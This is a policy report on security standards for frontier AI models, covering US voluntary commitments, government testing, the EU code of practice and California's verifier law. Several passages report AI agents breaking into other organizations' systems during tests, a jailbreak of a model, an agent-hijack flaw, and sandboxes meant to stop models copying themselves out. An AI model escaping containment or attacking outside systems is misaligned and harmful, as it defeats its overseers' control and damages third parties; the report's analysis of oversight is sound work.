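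Even with this pressure, many firms do not stay fully compliant. According to the Payment Security Reports from Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, 55.4 percent of firms met every requirement partway through the yearly cycle in 2016, 27.9 percent in 2019 and 43.4 percent in 2020. These firms had hired assessors, so the figures may not represent small merchants, and missing even one requirement counts as a failure. The results suggest that contracts can get firms to pass an annual check without getting them to maintain every control between checks.

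### Does AI have a gatekeeper?

The card brands can enforce their rules because most shops need to accept cards and can do so only through a bank that answers to the brands. Without similar leverage, an AI standard has to rely on reputation. Mitch and colleagues outline an industry-led scheme in which a developer registers its model, undergoes an outside audit and appears in a public register if it passes. They rate the scheme medium-low on both security and likely compliance. A developer that lost its certificate would be embarrassed but could keep selling.

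Cloud companies are the most obvious candidates for gatekeeper, since many developers rent computers from them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for these companies to check who their customers are, keep records, verify compliance and enforce rules. A cloud company could put the security standard in its contract and suspend a developer that broke it, much as a bank can stop processing a merchant's payments.

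Cloud hosts differ from card networks in several ways. Google and Microsoft both run large clouds and develop models, so they would be policing themselves and their competitors, whereas Visa does not run shops. Card fraud also costs the banks money, but a cloud host may lose little when someone steals a customer's model and misuses it. Developers with their own data centers do not need a host.

Checking how people use a model is harder than checking who trains one. Ansari notes that training involves a few large customers running long jobs, while use involves enormous numbers of small, often automated requests, and monitoring those requests affects users' privacy. Of the 20 mechanisms Ansari examines for governing models in use, 15 have some technical basis in today's commercial products. But that assessment assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that users have no more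 than medium skill. None of the mechanisms is adequate if a capable state runs the model. Users of open-weight models can also avoid the large clouds.

Cloud hosts could be useful gatekeepers for developers that rent computers from them, but much weaker ones for other developers. The largest developers, which matter most, are often the hardest to reach through cloud hosts.

A large buyer can do part of the same job. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which became a de facto requirement after a US executive order and later purchasing rules called for it. A government could have a standards body write the AI standard and then name that standard in government contracts, within the procurement limits described in the previous section.

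### Do the largest companies write the rules?

Campaigners say that the companies with the most to lose from strict standards dominate the committees. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that of the 143 JTC 21 members it identified, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55 percent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt also worry, in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. Wasi and colleagues warn that established firms can also capture a standard and make compliance too expensive for newcomers.

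The European Commission disputes the figures for JTC 21. It cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. Both counts could be roughly right if some of the independent experts are consultants whom the campaigners would count as industry.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's affiliations. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wrote in April 2026 that the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and membership raised significant issues (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).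 In November, she asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission's better argument is that the work needs people who build AI systems. If JTC 21 applied the conflict-of-interest rules that govern the Commission's own expert groups, companies that make AI could not take part. Other interests also have some influence. An association for small businesses leads the working group on quality management, and the EU pays consumer groups an average of €1.37 million a year, and trade-union groups an average of €366,000, to take part in standards work on all subjects. The Commission admits that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

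Headcounts capture only part of the problem, because national bodies cast the votes and a few well-prepared experts may write most of a draft. But recruiting voters can also decide the outcome. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote a widely used fire-safety code and vote at its annual meeting against allowing plastic conduit. The proposal to allow it lost by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube* (1988) that the steel company sued over this had no immunity from antitrust law.

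A government can guard against capture without excluding companies. It can pay for independent experts, ask participants to disclose their affiliations publicly before work starts, and keep the right to reject the result. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and the Commission can refuse to give a finished standard legal effect. A government with no law that gives standards legal effect can still decline to name a weak standard in its contracts.

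### When rivals agree on limits

Competitors who agree on a safety limit may also be agreeing to restrict what they sell. In the United States, that can break antitrust law, and a successful private plaintiff can collect three times its losses. Developers therefore have good reason to be cautious when a government asks them to agree on a standard among themselves, though they can also use the risk as an excuse for not agreeing on one.

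The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced the antitrust risk for standards bodies. Courts must judge their standards work under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, instead of condemning it automatically. If a body has disclosed the work to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, it is also liable only for the plaintiff's actual losses.

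This protection leaves a lot uncovered:

- It belongs to the organization. The companies that take part can still face triple damages.
- The organization needs open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. A club of developers such as the Frontier Model Forum would probably not qualify.
- Fixing prices, dividing up markets and swapping commercial information that the standard does not require all fall outside it.

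A rule on encrypting model weights or testing before release should carry fairly low antitrust risk, since companies remain free to compete on price and quality. An agreement to delay new models or cap their abilities is riskier because it limits output directly. A promise not to deal with firms that refuse the standard is also riskier. A good motive may not protect these agreements. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the engineers' ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. AI developers could reply that the engineers had suppressed price competition itself, but no court has tested that distinction in a case about limits on AI models.

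An official's encouragement does not remove the antitrust risk either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), a case about oil companies that propped up gasoline prices, the Supreme Court held that tacit government approval gave them no immunity. Formal procedures offer more protection. The Justice Department can state in a letter whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement, although private parties can still sue. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense for actions under certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises. A government can also set the limit itself and negotiate it with each developer separately, which lowers the risk as long as the companies do not use those talks to coordinate.

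## Setting the standard in a direct agreement between government and developers

Speed is the main attraction of negotiating directly with developers, since a government can have a finished text within weeks. The Trump administration took 59 days to produce its framework for reviewing powerful AI models, while Europe needed 41 months to publish its first standard for high-risk AI. The comparison is uneven, because the framework is only seven pages long and creates no legal duties. The drawbacks of direct talks are that outsiders may never see the terms, which may also leave out what happens when a test goes badly.

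The table compares four kinds of American instrument on six points: promises that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, testing agreements with CAISI, an executive order from June 2026, and the accord that technology executives signed in September 2026.

| | Promises of July 2023 | CAISI agreements, from 2024 | Order of June 2026 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Seven companies, rising to 16 | Anthropic and OpenAI, later Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | The president; developers choose whether to take part | Six companies and the president |
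| Which models | Generative models more powerful than any then released | "Major new models" | Models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold | "Frontier models", with no definition |
| What each side gives | Companies: testing, security and public reports. Government: nothing specific | Companies: access. Government: feedback | Companies: early access. Government: testing and help in choosing early users | Companies: four layers of control. Government: nothing specific |
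| What stays secret | Details too sensitive to publish | Most terms and many results | The tests, the threshold and the framework | Audit reports, unless a company publishes them |
| After a bad result | The company decides | The company decides | No published consequence | The company has to fix the problem |
| How a party leaves | No procedure | No published procedure | A developer stops taking part | No procedure |

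### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced commitments they had worked out with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and a fact sheet from the White House (2024) records that Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test models before release, with outside help, for risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity
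- share information about risks with governments and with each other
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff
- encourage outsiders to look for vulnerabilities and report them
- develop ways, such as watermarks, to show that AI made a sound or picture
- publish reports on what their models can do and where they fall short
- study harms to society such as bias and loss of privacy
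- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The promise about weights came closest to a security standard. A company would limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a program to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". Nobody defined that phrase, so two companies with very different defenses could both claim to have kept the promise.

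The promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. This excluded every model already in use, as well as any smaller model that was unusually good at one dangerous thing, such as hacking, but otherwise mediocre.

The promises did not require a company that found something alarming in its tests to hold the model back, and they included no procedure for leaving the agreement. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered much the same issues, which had not happened at the federal level by late 2026. President Biden built on the promises in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025. The promises did not legally depend on the order, but the officials who had negotiated them were gone, and no agency had a clear duty to follow up. A government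 that wants an agreement to survive a change of administration could at least name an office to maintain the text and ask each company to reconfirm it every year.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

The CAISI agreements are narrower, but they let the government examine the models themselves. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The institute would suggest safety improvements and work with both companies on better testing methods. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

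Outsiders know these terms mainly from announcements, which don't specify when early access begins or who decides that a model is "major". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover all the leading developers. The additions of 2026 extended coverage to more of the leading developers, but not all. Meta, for example, signed the September accord but is not among the five developers in the table.

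This kind of agreement works well when the testers find something the developer also wants to fix. OpenAI reported that in 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could combine them to take control of the agent's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. No penalty was necessary because OpenAI also wanted to keep attackers out of its customers' accounts.

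A dangerous ability is much harder to deal with when no quick repair can remove it. Suppose testers conclude that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the developer thinks its filters will stop such requests. No published term settles that disagreement, so the developer can release the model even after CAISI explains its concerns. A developer that no longer wants to take part can also withhold its next model from CAISI, and the announcements mention no notice period. If neither side says anything, the public may not find out.

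Britain's AI Security Institute works in a similar way. It is a research body inside the government with no power to license or block a model. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, then published reports on both. Testers can therefore publish results even when their agreements do not require it. The British government has also published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They are voluntary and fairly general, with little on when the institute gets a model or what happens if it objects. But they do show what the government has promised the companies on other subjects, such as the use of AI in public services, so readers can judge whether those interests might make the government a more lenient tester.

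### The order of June 2026

On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of a draft executive order because he feared it would weaken the American lead in AI. According to The Next Web, the draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate the most advanced models. Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

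The text he did sign, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a process that a developer can enter if it wishes:

1. While a model is still in development, the developer can ask whether it counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out tasks such as breaking into computers.
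3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that, for example, companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 March and the public on 1 April, government access could begin on 30 January, about two months before the public launch. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government its model three days before the partners got it would still comply with the order.

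In return for access, agencies must respect confidentiality, protect the developer's intellectual property and guard against leaks by their own staff. They share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might hand over a model and learn little. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that wants compensation if an agency leaks its model would have to rely on another law or sign a separate contract.

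The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreement. The Congressional Research Service says the review could also miss something if a major developer declines to take part, the threshold is too narrow, or the review time is too short. It adds that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract thieves. The order provides no new money, so it is unclear what resources the agencies will have for the benchmark.

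The review is voluntary, but a legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that it may be close to mandatory in practice when the NSA asks for it, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national-security grounds. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Neither the companies nor the government have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, so outsiders can't tell how many companies have refused.

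### A framework that few people have read

The order left most of the details to a framework, which officials finished by their 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials discussed the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

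Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued in early September. The Office of the National Cyber Director refused the request on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which links to the refusal letter, reports that the government withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. As of early November, the framework remained unpublished.

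The government relied on three exemptions for that document, covering classified information, information protected by another statute, and internal documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The classification claim is surprising because TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reported in the autumn that the benchmark was classified but the framework was not. The claim and the report could both be true if only a few passages of the framework are classified, but then one would expect the government to release the rest, and it told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate out any part. The exemption for internal documents may also be hard to defend if the companies saw the finished text. A court will have to decide whether the exemptions apply.

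The White House has a reasonable argument for keeping part of the review secret. It says that tests related to national security may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A published list of tasks would reveal to foreign governments which attacks American agencies worry about most, and a developer that wanted to avoid designation could use it to train its model to score just below the threshold. Companies will also hesitate to hand over an unreleased model unless they trust the government to protect their trade secrets.

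Some critics want the framework's text published. In a letter to the president, 28 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that the government was getting early access to very powerful technology, and possibly a say over who else could use it, without public oversight. They added that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

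Another complaint is that the framework favors large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the largest companies have seen the rules while smaller rivals have not. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its talks, though Forlini found that some smaller companies attended the August meeting. A small developer that did not attend can only find out whether its next model might be covered by asking the government.

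Protect Democracy also fears favoritism. Officials could speed up the review for a company the White House likes and delay it for one it dislikes, and outsiders could not compare the two. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Secrecy also makes it hard to learn from accidents. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, outsiders could not tell whether government reviewers had missed something, used outdated tests or never looked.

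Most of these arguments concern different parts of the review, so a government can treat the parts separately.

| Part of the review | Reason to withhold it | Reason to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Companies could train for them, and attackers could copy them | Outside experts could find mistakes |
| Threshold | Developers could aim just below it | Developers could tell whether it covers them |
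| Steps and time limits | Hardly any | Companies could plan, and outsiders could check for equal treatment |
| Legal basis | Confidential legal advice | Courts and Congress could judge it |
| Names of participants and partners | Partners could become targets for spies | Favoritism would be easier to spot |
| Results | Attackers could use flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Customers could protect themselves |

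There is a good case for keeping the test tasks secret, an arguable one for the threshold and a weak one for the procedure. The 28 organizations concede that the government may need to withhold some parts. A sensible compromise would be for the government to publish the steps, the time limits, the legal basis and a general description of the threshold, and to release results once developers have fixed the flaws.

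Secrecy also limits how a government can use its own standard. If the text is secret, hospitals cannot write it into contracts, insurers cannot ask for compliance with it, and ordinary auditors cannot check a company against it. Hospitals, insurers and auditors can all put pressure on a developer with little effort from the government, so a government with few legal powers has particular reason to publish as much of the standard as it can.

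### The September accord

The text of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is public. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI signed it on 29 September. Amazon's founder, the leaders of Microsoft and AMD, and executives from Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reports. Mark Zuckerberg praised the accord as a commitment by every major American lab. His description holds only if Microsoft and Amazon are not counted, though both develop large models and rent computers to other developers.

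The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the page. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
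2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord covers a model during training, which matters because a model can break into other systems before its release. It also introduces outside checks of a company's controls and gives directors a specific job. But none of the four layers mentions the theft of model weights, which the 2023 promises covered, so a company could satisfy all four and still keep its weights where a foreign intelligence service could copy them.

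Reports from the team and the auditor go to the board, and the four layers do not require anyone to send them to the government or publish them. The company has to fix any problem, but the accord sets no deadline and does not require the company to stop training or withdraw the model in the meantime. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that some commentators question how strict or clear the controls are. The accord has no legal force, but the president called it "morally binding".

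The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Because they are competitors, the antitrust limits from the previous section apply to these meetings.

### What the companies owe by January 2027

On 3 December administration officials and the six companies set dates for parts of the accord. CNA published most of the White House statement, and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the full sentence about technical controls.

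| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place |
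| 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The companies only have to produce a plan for the technical controls by the end of December, so a company could comply by announcing that its controls will be ready in 2028. The auditor arrives a month before the standards are due and will have little to audit at first, though arriving early could be useful if the auditor helps to test a draft. A board committee that met by 31 January would be reviewing standards that were only weeks old or not yet finished.

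The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum for all six companies, or a minimum that each company writes for itself and could set low. Under the second reading, signing commits each company to little more than it chooses, which would help explain why six competitors agreed so quickly. Officials could settle the question by asking the companies to publish the standards they adopt.

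They will soon have a chance to ask. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The president announced the group on 4 October, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the last of these dates.

### Can the government delay a release?

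No published term in any of the four instruments lets the government delay a release. Under section 3(c) of the June order, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The developer also picks the date on which the government's 30 days end.

The unpublished framework could still contain a promise by developers to delay a release if testers find a serious problem. Section 3(c) would probably allow that, because a company that volunteers to wait is not applying for a permit. There are hints of such arrangements. According to TecnoAndroid, Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit its most advanced models to selected partners. Government officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Neither the allegation nor this cooperation shows who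 would have prevailed if OpenAI had wanted to go ahead and the government had objected.

Officials have used a different law to take models off the market. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newly launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

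The trigger seems to have been a report from Amazon. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, writes that Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. White House officials then worried that China might obtain the model. Anthropic worked with the government on stronger security, and on 30 June it announced that the department had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* says Fable 5 returned to customers on 1 July.

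The government therefore kept two models off the market for almost three weeks without using any of the voluntary agreements. But export controls are a clumsy substitute for a power to delay releases:

- They came into play after the launch, when customers had already begun to use the models. Attackers could have done the same.
- The order was aimed at foreigners and reached Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart. A developer with good identity checks could have kept serving its American customers.
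- The shutdown also took the models away from people who might have used them to find and fix security flaws.
- It worked only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

The episode also affects later negotiations. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor has more reason to submit its models voluntarily, since an early review may reveal a problem before it becomes an emergency. It also has more reason to be careful about what it reveals, because the officials who test a model may pass their findings to officials who can restrict it. A government that wants candid cooperation should decide in advance how it may use test results.

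A written delay clause could meet some of these concerns. For example, a developer might promise to wait up to 14 days if testers report a specific danger in writing. The government would have to give its evidence, a senior official outside the testing team would review it, and the 14-day period would pause only if both sides agreed. If the developer went ahead anyway, the government could say so publicly. The developer would face a limited delay instead of an open-ended shutdown, and the testers would have time to make their case. Both sides would keep their other legal rights, so the clause would not fully protect a company from export controls.

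Anthropic has asked for a law, which would be stronger than a clause of this sort. After the shutdown, it said that the government should have the power to stop developers from releasing unsafe models, under a legal procedure that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in clearer rules, having just lost access to its own best models. But a statute would also bind developers that had not signed an agreement, which a direct agreement cannot do.

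## Tying a negotiated standard to law, and how the three routes compare

A legislature can give legal force to a standard or code that somebody else drafted. It sets a broad duty, such as protecting a model against theft, and attaches a legal consequence to the standard or code. The consequence may be strong, such as a fine for breaking the standard, or weak, such as a provision that courts may consider an audit. This arrangement, called co-regulation, spares the government from writing technical rules itself, but it still needs a statute.

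### What a presumption of conformity is worth

The EU's AI Act uses a method that European product law has used for decades. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and the European Commission asks a standards organization to work out the details. If the Commission accepts the resulting standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonized standard". Under *Article 40* of the Act, regulators must then presume that a system or model that conforms to the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities.

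Suppose a harmonized standard required two employees to approve every copy made of a model's weights. A developer that follows the rule can produce its approval records, and a regulator that still finds the protection inadequate has to show why. A developer that uses a different safeguard breaks no law and may be just as secure, but it has to explain, with its own evidence, how its method satisfies the Act.

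The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so a standard on protecting weights would not help a developer accused of releasing a model that gives dangerous advice. Nor does it protect a developer that falsely claims to follow the standard. The main danger for the government is a weak standard, because companies that follow it become harder to challenge.

The presumption does not yet exist in practice for the most powerful models. The delayed JTC 21 standards cover only high-risk systems, so developers of general-purpose models have a code of practice instead.

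### How the European code came about

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers, the companies that place models on the market, when their general-purpose models have "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires these providers to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the code is meant to explain what is adequate.

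Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, organized the process, and roughly a thousand companies, academics, civil-society groups and others could comment on successive drafts. The work began in September 2024. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) notes that the code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July. That left developers about three weeks before their legal duties began on 2 August, although the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

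The text became shorter during drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The third draft also replaced key performance indicators, numerical targets that would have let an outsider measure a company's progress, with stricter reporting duties.

### What the code requires on security

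Commitment 6 of the code's safety and security chapter deals with theft and unauthorized access. It works in steps:

1. The developer names the attackers its defenses should stop. They must include outsiders who do not work for a state, the developer's own insiders, and any other attackers it expects.
2. It adopts safeguards strong enough for that goal. The code lists many, such as registering every place where weights are stored, encrypting them, limiting access and checking the backgrounds of staff.
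3. If it departs from a listed safeguard, it uses another that achieves the same purpose.
4. It keeps the protection in place until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The code also treats the model as a possible insider threat. Its safeguards include sandboxes, which are closed environments that should keep a model from copying itself to outside systems.

This is far more specific than the "appropriately secure environment" that companies promised the White House in 2023. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise find that the code requires extensive cybersecurity and measures against misuse, while the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents. But the developer still makes the most important choice, which is what attackers to plan for. Foreign intelligence services are not on the minimum list, so a developer that does not expect them can set a lower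 security goal. The commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but each strong open-weight release reduces the number of models the commitment protects.

Developers have to send the AI Office their safety framework, a report on each model and reports of serious incidents. Under the September accord, reports go to the company's own board.

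### Who signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Of the six companies in the American accord, three have signed the European code in full, SpaceX has signed one chapter through xAI, and Meta and Nvidia have not signed.

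Names can also disappear from the European Commission's list of signatories without explanation. Eight of the 28 signatories on an earlier version, all lesser-known organizations, are missing from the current one. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have decided that they do not develop general-purpose models.

### What a signature changes

A developer that sells in the EU must obey the Act whether or not it signs, so it only has to decide which way of proving compliance is cheaper.

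According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. Other developers have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the code point by point. Even a company that rejects the code may therefore end up measuring itself against it. Developers who haven't signed may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

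*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller penalties. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. But signing the code gives no presumption of conformity, and the Commission can still conclude that a signatory broke the law.

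A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would lose the simpler route to compliance and draw attention to itself, and all its legal duties would remain. Updates are more of a problem, because signatories have to decide again whether to sign a revised text, and some may refuse if it is much stricter. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

### From questions to fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from these providers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

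The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and another went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says each request must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for wrong or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

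The Commission's first hard case came in summer 2026, when, during tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models attacked three organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a press report of 14 October that the AI Office asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described these requests in much the same terms as the August questions, so the two sets may overlap.

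On 6 November the Commission asked both companies specifically about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The Commission also wants to know how the companies changed their security afterwards and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

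The next step may be a formal investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission had not announced a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

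Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A government that writes a similar law should state whether its security duties apply during development, since a model can do damage before release.

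The Commission also needs enough people to check what it receives. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the safety unit has just over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. Uuk describes an open letter in which several nonprofits, researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to become able to verify those claims, and to proceed to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

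A slow investigation would not necessarily let a company escape a fine, because the Commission's draft procedural rules would restart the five-year deadline for fines after any of six investigative steps, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under the draft, companies could also see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

### California approves the verifiers

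California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, legally recognizes the verifiers who check AI companies. The office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework and says it takes effect on 1 January. Descriptions of earlier drafts still circulate and differ from the law on who approves the verifiers and what a developer gains.

Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an AI auditor can be a person, a company, a university or a nonprofit. The state's Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization" if it has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the application rules and criteria. It has to consider whether the auditor:

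- can assess a system's risks and explain the measures and methods it uses
- has enough technical staff
- manages conflicts of interest
- is free from the control of the company it assesses

An auditor may charge the company market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an auditor that misrepresents facts, keeps poor records or has lapses in its own cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

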